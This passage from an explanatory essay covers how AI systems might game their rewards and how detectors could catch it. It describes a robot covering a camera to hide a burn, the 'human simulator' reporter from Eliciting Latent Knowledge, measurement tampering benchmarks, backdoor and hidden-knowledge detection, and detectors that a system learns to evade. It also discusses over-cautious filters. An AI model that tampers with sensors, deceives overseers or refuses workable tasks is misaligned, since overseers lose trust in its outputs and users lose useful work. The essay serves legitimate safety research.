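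The essay then considers *model-utility learning*. A world model learns to predict readings without any goal, and a separate classifier learns to label the states that the world model infers. The plan to cover the camera now scores badly, because the predicted state includes a towel on the lens and a hot pan against the cook's hand. If the world model later changes, engineers can retrain the classifier on the original examples. This design removes the incentive to cover the camera only if the world model represents the burn and the classifier has learned to detect it. (No classifier can help if the burn and a harmless event would produce identical readings throughout.)

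### Labels come from a chain of causes

The classifier may learn the wrong concept even when the world model is excellent. In the kitchen, a pan touches a hand and a camera records it. A labeller watches the clip, decides that it shows a burn, and presses a button. The designer wants the label to refer to the contact between the pan and the hand, but a concept based on any later step could also fit the examples.

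Later links in the chain from event to label can fit the labels better than the event itself. Suppose a labeller marks 980 of 1,000 clips correctly but marks 20 burns as harmless because steam hid them. The concept "someone was burnt" matches 980 of the labels, while "the labeller would see a burn" matches all 1,000. Arbital imagines a labeller who slips on a banana peel and accidentally marks a scarf as a strawberry. The most accurate model of the labels would then have to include the banana peel.

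Negative examples cannot teach the classifier that "whatever people labelled as a burn" is the wrong concept, because an engineer would need an example that people had labelled both as a burn and as harmless. A robot whose classifier had learned this concept might again score 9 for covering the camera, because a person watching the footage would see no burn.

How much this matters depends on the learner. One biased towards short rules might settle on "someone was burnt", despite its 20 errors, over a detailed model of one labeller's eyesight. According to Arbital, the problem should appear when a machine models its labellers well enough to predict their mistakes. A classifier could therefore learn the right concept in early tests and a different one after engineers retrained it with a better world model.

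Arbital and *Stable Pointers to Value II* discuss several remedies:

- The robot could keep to plans that closely resemble its positive examples. If people always bought the strawberry from one supermarket, it would go to the same supermarket. A kitchen robot limited in this way would leave the camera uncovered, as its demonstrators did, but it would also miss better ways of cooking.
- People could classify imagined scenes, including a burn in a kitchen with no camera and no labeller. Their answers would separate the two concepts. However, somebody has to turn the world model's states into descriptions that people understand.
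- The training method could forbid the classifier to use anything the world model represents about the labeller. But a sufficiently complicated description of the object might contain a hidden model of the labeller's reactions.

Letting the robot test the two concepts by experiment makes the problem worse. If it builds a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, the labeller presses the button, which supports the concept "whatever makes the labeller press the button".

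### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described a more general version in 2020 and called it the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as whether the cook is in pain, and no sensor measures these things. To specify a goal, the designer must connect each one to something in the robot's world model.

The connection can fail in several ways. The world model may have no variable that corresponds to pain, since a model trained to predict images needs to represent pain only if pain affects the images. It may have such a variable but usually leave it uncomputed to save computation. The readings may not determine the variable's value. Or the person's concept may not correspond to anything, as when a child asks the robot not to disturb the ghost in the pantry.

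A large pretrained model probably has internal variables for burns, because it can describe burns accurately. To produce a label, the designer still has to identify those variables and connect them to the reward. Wentworth's argument explains why replacing readings with inferred states leaves part of the specification unwritten. It does not propose a design, so it removes no incentive by itself.

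### When the reward itself is wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) treat sensor errors and software bugs as one problem. They extend the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning so that the reward a robot observes can differ from the true reward. When its camera is covered, the kitchen robot observes a reward of 9 points for rushing, but the true reward is −91. It would also observe 9 if rushing were harmless, so it cannot detect the error from the number alone. Everitt and colleagues found that traditional methods do poorly in this setting, even with strong simplifying assumptions and attempts to compensate for the corruption.

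Everitt and colleagues investigate two remedies. One is to give the robot richer data, for example by having it infer the reward from how people behave (*inverse reinforcement learning*). If a cook demonstrates the task by keeping the camera clear and handling pans slowly, that is evidence that the 9 points are wrong. They conclude that richer data can sometimes completely solve the problem of systematic sensor errors. But the robot still has an incentive to tamper wherever the extra data contain the same error.

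The other remedy is to add randomness so that the robot optimises less hard. Suppose it has 100 plans, and covering the camera scores highest. A robot that always takes the best plan will cover the camera every time, but one that picks at random from its 20 best plans will do so 5% of the time. If 15 of those 20 plans involve some kind of tampering, it will tamper 75% of the time. Randomness makes tampering less frequent but does not lower its score. Everitt and colleagues claim only that randomness partially manages the problem, under some assumptions.

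### The guarded diamond

In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked whether engineers could get the answer directly from the world model. They imagined an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A network called the *predictor* forecasts what the vault's cameras will record after any sequence of actions, and people approve a sequence if the forecast footage shows the diamond in place. But a thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The diamond would still appear to be in place, although the predictor may have had to represent the theft to forecast the footage correctly.

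To extract that information, engineers train a second network, the *reporter*. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question, such as "is the diamond in the vault?", and outputs an answer. They train it on cases where people can tell what happened.

Two different reporters would fit these examples. A *direct translator* outputs what happened according to the predictor's state. A *human simulator* outputs what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly. But when the thief uses the picture and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Engineers cannot label this case correctly for the training set, because they believe the diamond is there.

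One proposed remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, but this can fail if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. The penalty is meant to rule out a human simulator, which needs a model of how people interpret video. That seems harder than looking up one fact, as a direct translator does. But suppose the predictor has no variables for diamonds or hands, only for the motion of tiny regions of matter. A direct translator would then need a long program to find the diamond, and the program might get longer with each more advanced predictor. A model of a person would stay about the same length, so past some point the penalty would favour the human simulator.

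The report's goal is a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. Such a counterexample does not show how often a complexity penalty would fail with the networks engineers actually build.

### A benchmark for tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the diamond story into an experiment with short computer programs. Each program starts with a vault, a list containing an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber then act on the vault. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

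In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves behind an equally hard rock. The protector has already changed the other two measurements so that they always give the results expected for a diamond. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone. The paper calls this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

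The researchers generated 5,000 trusted programs from simple actions that cannot produce a fake positive, so the measurements could serve as correct labels. They also generated 20,000 untrusted programs and gave the detectors no true labels for them. Of these, 8,000 were real positives, 2,000 were fake positives, 7,000 had only negative measurements, and 3,000 had both positive and negative measurements.

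The researchers first trained a language model to predict all the measurements from a program's text. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the model's internal state as input. The most successful probe learned to tell trusted programs from programs whose measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with some of the measurements but not all. The researchers then used the probe to look for similar signs of interference in programs whose measurements were all positive. A kitchen robot that covered one of two cameras would leave comparable evidence, because one camera would show a burn and the other only cloth.

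This probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 for ranking real positives above fake ones. Another probe, trained to separate trusted from untrusted positives, reached 0.91. The paper describes such results in one place as almost matching a detector trained on the true labels, and in another as not close to it.

The researchers also chose a threshold for each probe without using true labels, aiming to let through 5% of the fake positives. The probes actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Thresholds this strict also reject real positives. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, the 0.93 probe would reject about 38% of the real positives at its threshold.

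The methods did less well on the paper's other three datasets:

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | Three ways of auditing its bank account | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | The tampering probe beat the baselines but fell short of a detector trained on true labels |
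| Computer functions | Five to ten test cases | The simple baselines did better than the new methods |

The functions most closely resemble a problem that engineers already have, since a function can pass all its tests and still be wrong. But neither the functions nor the edited texts include failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which was the clue that helped with the diamonds.

### Is tampering easier to detect than other hidden facts?

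*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* gives two reasons to think tampering can be detected. First, failed attempts at tampering can leave evidence, as in the diamond programs. Second, when tampering makes several sensors agree, they agree for a different reason than usual, and that difference might be visible inside a model trained to predict their readings.

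A commenter objected that training an AI system against a tampering detector also trains it to tamper without being detected. The reply was that a probe of the system's internal state might still detect tampering, because the system would get its high reward for a recognisably different reason. The benchmark cannot settle this because its programs were fixed in advance, so nothing in the experiment was learning to evade the probes. The last section's drawer experiments give some reason to side with the commenter.

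The approach also assumes that untampered sensors would be sufficient. That may be true for a burn in front of two cameras and a thermal sensor, but it is false for food poisoning that starts the next morning.

### Later results

Later studies report some higher scores, but on related problems. Several use "quirky" language models, which researchers have trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts that simple probes could recover the correct answers from these models' internal states even when the models output wrong ones. This is encouraging for the direct translator. However, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many ways of flagging unusual internal activity in these models. Detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think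 the technique may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but is not yet ready for high-stakes uses.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the strongest scores, for detecting *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how each change affects the output on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the network processes the new input normally, the effects on the new input should correlate with the effects on the trusted examples. If a backdoor produced the output, the correlation should be weaker. The method's ROC-AUC was at least 0.98 for every type of language-model backdoor tested, including in models trained to disguise their internal activity. A deliberately planted trigger may be easier to distinguish from normal processing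 than a camera-covering habit that a robot picked up while learning to cook.

Other researchers train a model to hide a fact and then try to extract it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. The most effective techniques in all their settings involved writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to withhold what it knew about code vulnerabilities. It resisted the extraction methods its creators tried, although its written reasoning still contained evidence of the solution it withheld. A method's success on easier test models is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a harder one.

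### The argument from human instincts

Byrnes thinks people are evidence that a solution exists. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that the human brain has a reward function too, with rules such as "pain is bad" and "eating when you're hungry is good", and that this function leads to compassion and respect for norms, "at least, sometimes". If he is right, at least one reward function can make a learner care about other people's injuries, even though people can't directly feel anyone else's pain.

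Byrnes's tentative explanation starts with crude detectors that genes can build, such as one for a large spider in view. If fear came only from this detector, closing your eyes would end it, just as the towel ends the robot's penalty. Byrnes proposes that the brain also trains a predictor on the detector's output. The predictor receives thoughts as well as sights, so it can still respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. For compassion, the crude detectors respond to things like faces and voices, and the predictor updates only when a person is present. People therefore don't unlearn their concern for friends who are out of sight.

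A robot designer could copy part of this by training a violation predictor on the world model's states and stopping its updates whenever a camera was covered. The predictor would keep responding to a burn it could infer, but the policy could still learn to exploit any mistakes the predictor had when its updates stopped. Byrnes says his neuroscience needs much more work, especially experimental data. He also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

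Human beings are also an imperfect existence proof, because people with the same instincts can be very cruel. Upbringing and institutions may explain much of why people behave well. A commenter made this point about another of Byrnes's examples, learning to drive. New drivers learn quickly partly because they have years of experience of the world and because roads are designed for human drivers. A robot with a human-like reward function but no human upbringing might turn out quite differently.

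Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot refer directly to learned concepts. Each brain forms its own concept of an injured friend after birth, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it. On this view, compassion must develop from crude rewards and experience. If he is right, a learner might come to care about injuries even if its reward function does not refer to them.

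One objection is that genes may reach a learned concept indirectly. Byrnes's predictor would do this by learning which thoughts tend to accompany a signal from the crude detector, so the genome would not have to locate particular neurons. A practical objection is that if crude rewards can produce concern for injuries, they can also produce other goals. The kitchen robot's designer cannot learn from Turner's argument which rewards and experiences would lead to the right one. Byrnes also acknowledges that nobody yet knows the right reward function.

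## How can a detector be tested, and what if it is unsure?

Even if designers cannot guarantee that a detector has learned the right concept, they can measure how often it is wrong and make the robot cautious when the detector is unsure. Both are harder than they seem because violations are rare.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose the kitchen robot's detector labels one observation per second, and one observation in a million shows a violation. Suppose it also catches 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless observations. That would be far better than any vision-language model Tabbara and colleagues tested.

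A million observations take about 12 days. In that time the detector will probably catch the one violation, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, or one every 17 minutes. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

A second detector with the same error rates could help. If the robot reacts only when both raise an alarm, it still catches 98% of violations, and almost half of the alarms it reacts to are real. These figures hold only if the two detectors' errors are independent, and steam on a shared camera lens could cause errors in both.

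### How many test violations are enough?

Suppose engineers test the detector on 300 independent violations and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the test shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n tests without a miss is roughly 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one violation in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 violations without a miss. If the detector missed one of the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

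The tests must also resemble the violations the robot will meet. Three hundred burns staged by one actor in one afternoon amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. The engineers also need enough tests of each kind of injury, because a detector can do well overall but poorly on one kind. If only ten of the 300 violations were scalds and the detector caught all ten, its miss rate for scalds could still be as high as 26%. The engineers would also need to repeat the test after training a robot against the detector, because training changes which violations occur.

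### When should the robot act on a doubt?

If a detector gives a probability instead of a label, the designer can set the threshold by comparing costs. Let p be the probability that an action will injure someone. If the robot goes ahead, the expected cost is p times the cost of an injury. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Stopping is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

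If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is almost exactly the probability that an alarm in the first example is real. If an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop at every alarm, even though 999 in 1,000 are false.

The formula assumes that stopping prevents the injury and causes no new one, which isn't always true of a robot arm. It also assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about one in 1,000 of the cases given a probability of 0.1% really are violations. Many detectors' scores are not calibrated. For example, Kim and colleagues' camera-only model gave very low probabilities to real spills. Calibration is hard to check at such low values. Among 10,000 cases given a probability of 0.1%, the engineers should expect only about ten violations, give or take three.

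### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot can also be uncertain about the reward itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not account for. If it follows the reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

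Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It works in five steps:

1. Alice writes a reward that produces good behaviour on her test maps.
2. The robot lists other rewards she might have intended, each with its own weights for the types of terrain.
3. For each candidate, the robot calculates how likely Alice would have been to write her reward if that candidate were what she really wanted.
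4. It uses these likelihoods to update the probability of each candidate.
5. It chooses a route that does well even under the least favourable of the plausible candidates.

The third step uses this formula:

likelihood of the written reward is proportional to exp(β × average intended reward of the behaviour it produces on the test maps)

The number β represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. Suppose β is 1, and Alice could either penalise grass or ignore it. If she penalises it, the robot takes a long dirt path. Otherwise it takes a short cut across the grass. If she dislikes grass, the path is worth 2 to her and the short cut 0, so she writes the penalty with probability e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%. If she doesn't mind grass, the path is worth 1 and the short cut 2, so the probability is 27%. If the odds were even beforehand, seeing her write the penalty raises the probability that she dislikes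 grass to 77%.

Her reward provides no such evidence about lava. On maps without lava, rewards that penalise it and rewards that ignore it produce the same behaviour, so the probabilities keep their initial values.

The last step matters because averaging would ignore this uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. A direct route takes six steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes ten. The lava might be worth −5, 0 or +5 points, with equal probability. The direct route scores 14 on average and the detour 10, so a robot that maximised the average would cross the lava. In the worst case the direct route scores 9, so a cautious robot would take the detour.

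Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps. Lava was absent from the training map and covered about 5% of each test map, and they counted the runs in which the robot entered it. There were four versions:

- In the simplest, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, but Alice's reward gave it no meaningful weight.
- In another, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal robot sometimes went to these squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed.
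- In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava indicator. Alice's reward came from a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of each familiar terrain.
- In the last, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

The cautious robot avoided lava more reliably than the literal one, and did about as well with the 50 raw numbers as in the simple versions. The classifier version was much harder for every method. With several lava squares on a map, the classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one as a target. This version is closest to the kitchen robot, whose reward also depends on a classifier's output.

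The method has other limits. It avoids anything unfamiliar, including things Alice would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. It also cannot be expected to work if none of the candidate rewards is close to what Alice wants. The experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they used a simulated Alice whose mistakes followed a simple model.

Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point to compare routes with. If that reference point is staying still, the robot may not move at all when it is very unsure. In an early comparison, the researchers got the best results by using the robot's average behaviour on the training map, so that it fell back on what was familiar.

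### Asking the designer

The robot could also ask Alice what she meant. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the computer shows the designer a small set of reward functions and asks her to choose the best one.

In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy flights. She writes a reward that picks a $7 non-stop flight from the test list but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The program then offers her two rewards, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Her original reward could not reveal this because it showed only which flight she liked best. Comparing worse options provides more information. With ten candidate rewards, choosing the best has ten possible results, while enough pairwise comparisons can distinguish all 3,628,800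 possible rankings.

The program looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict but Alice would be fairly sure of. It can also ask her to adjust the weight of one feature while the others stay fixed.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated flight lists and grid maps. After as few as five answers, small questions led to better decisions in new settings than the original method did, even when the program chose the questions at random. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further. However, the researchers simulated the answers with the same model of human error that the program used to interpret them, and a real designer's mistakes might not fit that model. The questions also cannot determine the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, so Alice would still have to think of lava herself.

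### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A safety filter that uses a world model can fail where the robot has the least experience. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must keep out of a forbidden region missing from the world model's training data. When the model predicted the result of driving into the region, the car jumped to a safe position elsewhere in the prediction. A filter relying on this prediction would let the car enter.

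Their remedy is to train several predictors on the same data, each from a different random start, and measure how much they disagree. The measure has to separate ignorance from chance. Suppose a pot will fall to the left or the right. If two predictors both give each side a 50% chance, they agree that the outcome is random. If one is certain of left and the other of right, at least one of them doesn't know what will happen. The following quantity separates the two cases:

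disagreement = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the second. (The paper uses a different kind of entropy, which is easier to compute for its predictors.) If an action's disagreement exceeds a limit, the filter treats the action as a failure, even if the failure classifier scores the predicted state as safe.

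Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs with each filter.

| What the filter avoids | Finished safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
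| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with chance and ignorance not separated | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement to a filter for known failures cut failures by a third. The version that did not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance interfered more often and left many more runs unfinished. It failed two points less often, but that difference is small enough to be luck.

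The researchers also tried the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with the new filter than with the old one.

The disagreement limit comes from conformal calibration on familiar runs, so the statistical guarantee covers only how often the filter flags familiar situations, not what share of new dangers it will catch. In a simulated driving task, loosening the limit by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. The paper also warns that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations, and it assumes that no unexpected disturbance or visual distraction appears while the robot is working.

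The unfamiliar things this filter flags are often harmless, and it can miss dangers that look familiar. For example, a kitchen robot might pause at a new tablecloth but still hand someone a hot pan that looked like all the others.

### Showing the robot what to avoid

Most safety filters use a fixed definition of failure, but a cook may want the robot to sweep crumbs to the left of the table today and keep them away from there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint by showing the robot a picture of the result to avoid.

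The filter converts the picture and the current scene into lists of numbers and counts a failure when the two become too similar. The world model's own numbers worked poorly for this comparison, so the researchers trained a small extra network to make similarity reflect the distance between objects' positions. They then trained the filter with random images from the world model's training data as the things to avoid.

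In a simulated driving test, AnySafe kept the car safe for 92.4% of safe starting positions, compared with 83.6% without the extra network. A filter trained for one fixed region scored 90.8%, though the researchers tested it only on that region. Users can also choose how much clearance the car keeps. When the researchers calibrated AnySafe for 30, 40 and 50 centimetres, the car's closest approach averaged 38, 48 and 57 centimetres.

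On a real table, the researchers compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained to protect a different area. When they gave AnySafe a picture of sweets lying between two of these areas, it identified the new area as forbidden, which none of the fixed filters did.

AnySafe is designed for constraint images seen during the world model's training. The extra network needs detailed labels, in this case the objects' positions, and those labels also determine which part of the picture matters. A photograph of a pan beside a child could mean "keep pans away from children" or "keep everything off this part of the floor". Because AnySafe learned to compare positions, it would more likely apply something like the second.

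### Why a yes-or-no label is not enough

A failure classifier trained on yes-or-no labels may give a hot pan almost the same high safety score at 30 centimetres from the cook's hand as at 2 centimetres, and the score may then drop suddenly at contact. The labels distinguish safe from unsafe but don't include the distance to danger. A filter can't use such a score to find a small correction that would make an action safer, so it often has to replace the action completely.

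A *control barrier function* is a safety score that limits how fast the robot may approach danger:

score after the action ≥ α × score now

If α is 0.9, the score can fall by at most 10% in one step. From a score of 1, the robot may take an action that leads to 0.95 but not one that leads to 0.8. The filter chooses the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. The filter works only if the score falls gradually.

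*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gets a smoother score from the same yes-or-no labels. During training, the researchers penalise the classifier if its score changes too steeply between a safe example and a failed one. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest one-step change in the score from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, without making the classifier less accurate. They also train the filter on actions the robot would take during its task, because otherwise it learns mainly from very cautious actions and estimates the safety of other actions badly.

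The LatentCBF filter was tested on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Each filter had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a safe policy when needed | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Makes the smallest correction, steep score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF (smallest correction, smooth score) | 0% | 20% | 80% |

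The first two filters prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead. LatentCBF also prevented the spills, and still let the robot lift the bag in most trials. All its stalls came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the policy had not learned to handle. By the rule of three, no spills in 60 trials is still consistent with a spill rate of up to about 5%. The method also has no formal safety guarantee.

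### Must a safe detector refuse ambiguous cases?

In the three-sensor kitchen, two detectors fitted all seven labelled combinations but disagreed about the eighth. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an online post about learning human concepts from easy cases, argued that in such cases a detector can't be both safe and always correct. Two worlds could have the same labelled cases but different right answers to a new case. The labels can't show which world the detector is in, so to be safe in both it must answer "no" to the new case, even though that is wrong in one of them.

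The reply was that this argument would make all statistical learning impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs could always have had a different question in mind, but classifiers still learn to tell the two apart. People also learn each other's concepts from very few examples, and can often tell when someone else has understood.

How often a detector must decline to label a case depends on which rules are still candidates. If every possible rule is allowed, then for any new combination of sensor readings, some of the rules that fit the labelled examples will call it a violation and others won't. A detector that declined whenever two candidate rules gave different labels would therefore decline on everything outside its labelled examples.

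Refusing to answer can be practical when there are fewer candidate rules. Suppose the designer assumes that handles burn people above some fixed temperature, and has labelled a handle at 40°C harmless and one at 70°C a burn. Any cut-off between the two fits both labels, so the robot must refuse to answer between 40°C and 70°C, but it can answer at any other temperature. A third label, at 55°C, would halve that range. If the assumption is right, the robot never gives a wrong answer. But burns also depend on how long someone holds the handle, so a label from a one-second touch could be wrong for a one-minute grip.

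The designer could settle for a weaker guarantee, the kind ordinary learning theory offers, which limits the share of wrong answers instead of ruling them out. It is more useful when mistakes do little harm than when a single mistake could blind somebody.

A planning robot also doesn't need to decide every case. If it can't tell whether a handle is too hot to pass to the cook, it can put the pan on the hob and let her pick it up with a cloth.

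### The cost of caution

A robot that refuses every task is useless, but it will rank first on any measure that counts only injuries, because it never injures anyone by acting.

Penalizing unfinished runs makes the comparison fairer, but refusing to act can still give a lower total penalty. In the block-pulling test, the filter that used disagreement failed in 20% of runs and ran out of time in 8%. If an unfinished run counts as 1 point and a failure as k points, 100 runs with this filter total 20k + 8 points, while leaving the robot switched off totals 100. The filter is worth using only if k is below 4.6, which may be reasonable for toy blocks. If a failure is an injury that counts 1,000 times as much as an unfinished task, the robot must fail in fewer than one run in 1,000 to be worth switching on.

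Engineers therefore need to test the whole robot as well as its detector. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, found that a vision network that worked well in a failure classifier did not necessarily make a good safety filter. Retraining the vision networks along with the filters usually reduced violations but made some filters too cautious. In one simulated driving task, retraining a network called ResNet cut the average number of violations per run from 54.8 to 19.7, but the share of runs in which the car reached its goal fell from 42% to 20%. Without a filter, the car always reached its goal but averaged 61.1 violations per run.

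Asking a person is often better than refusing, but it takes time and the answer may be wrong. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a needless stop, 1,000 for an injury and 0.2 for delaying dinner with a question. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask whenever the probability of injury is between 0.02% and 80%. If the person wrongly answers "safe" in 5% of dangerous cases, the upper limit falls to about 1.6%, and above that the robot should stop without asking.

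People can also be too slow. A cook can't answer a question about a falling pan in time, so the robot has to ask before it picks the pan up. If it asks at every alarm in the first example, she will get a question every 17 minutes, and the right answer will nearly always be "it's fine", so she may start giving that answer without looking. Even a person whose job is to answer such questions can get one wrong, as the remote worker did when a Waymo car asked about a school bus.
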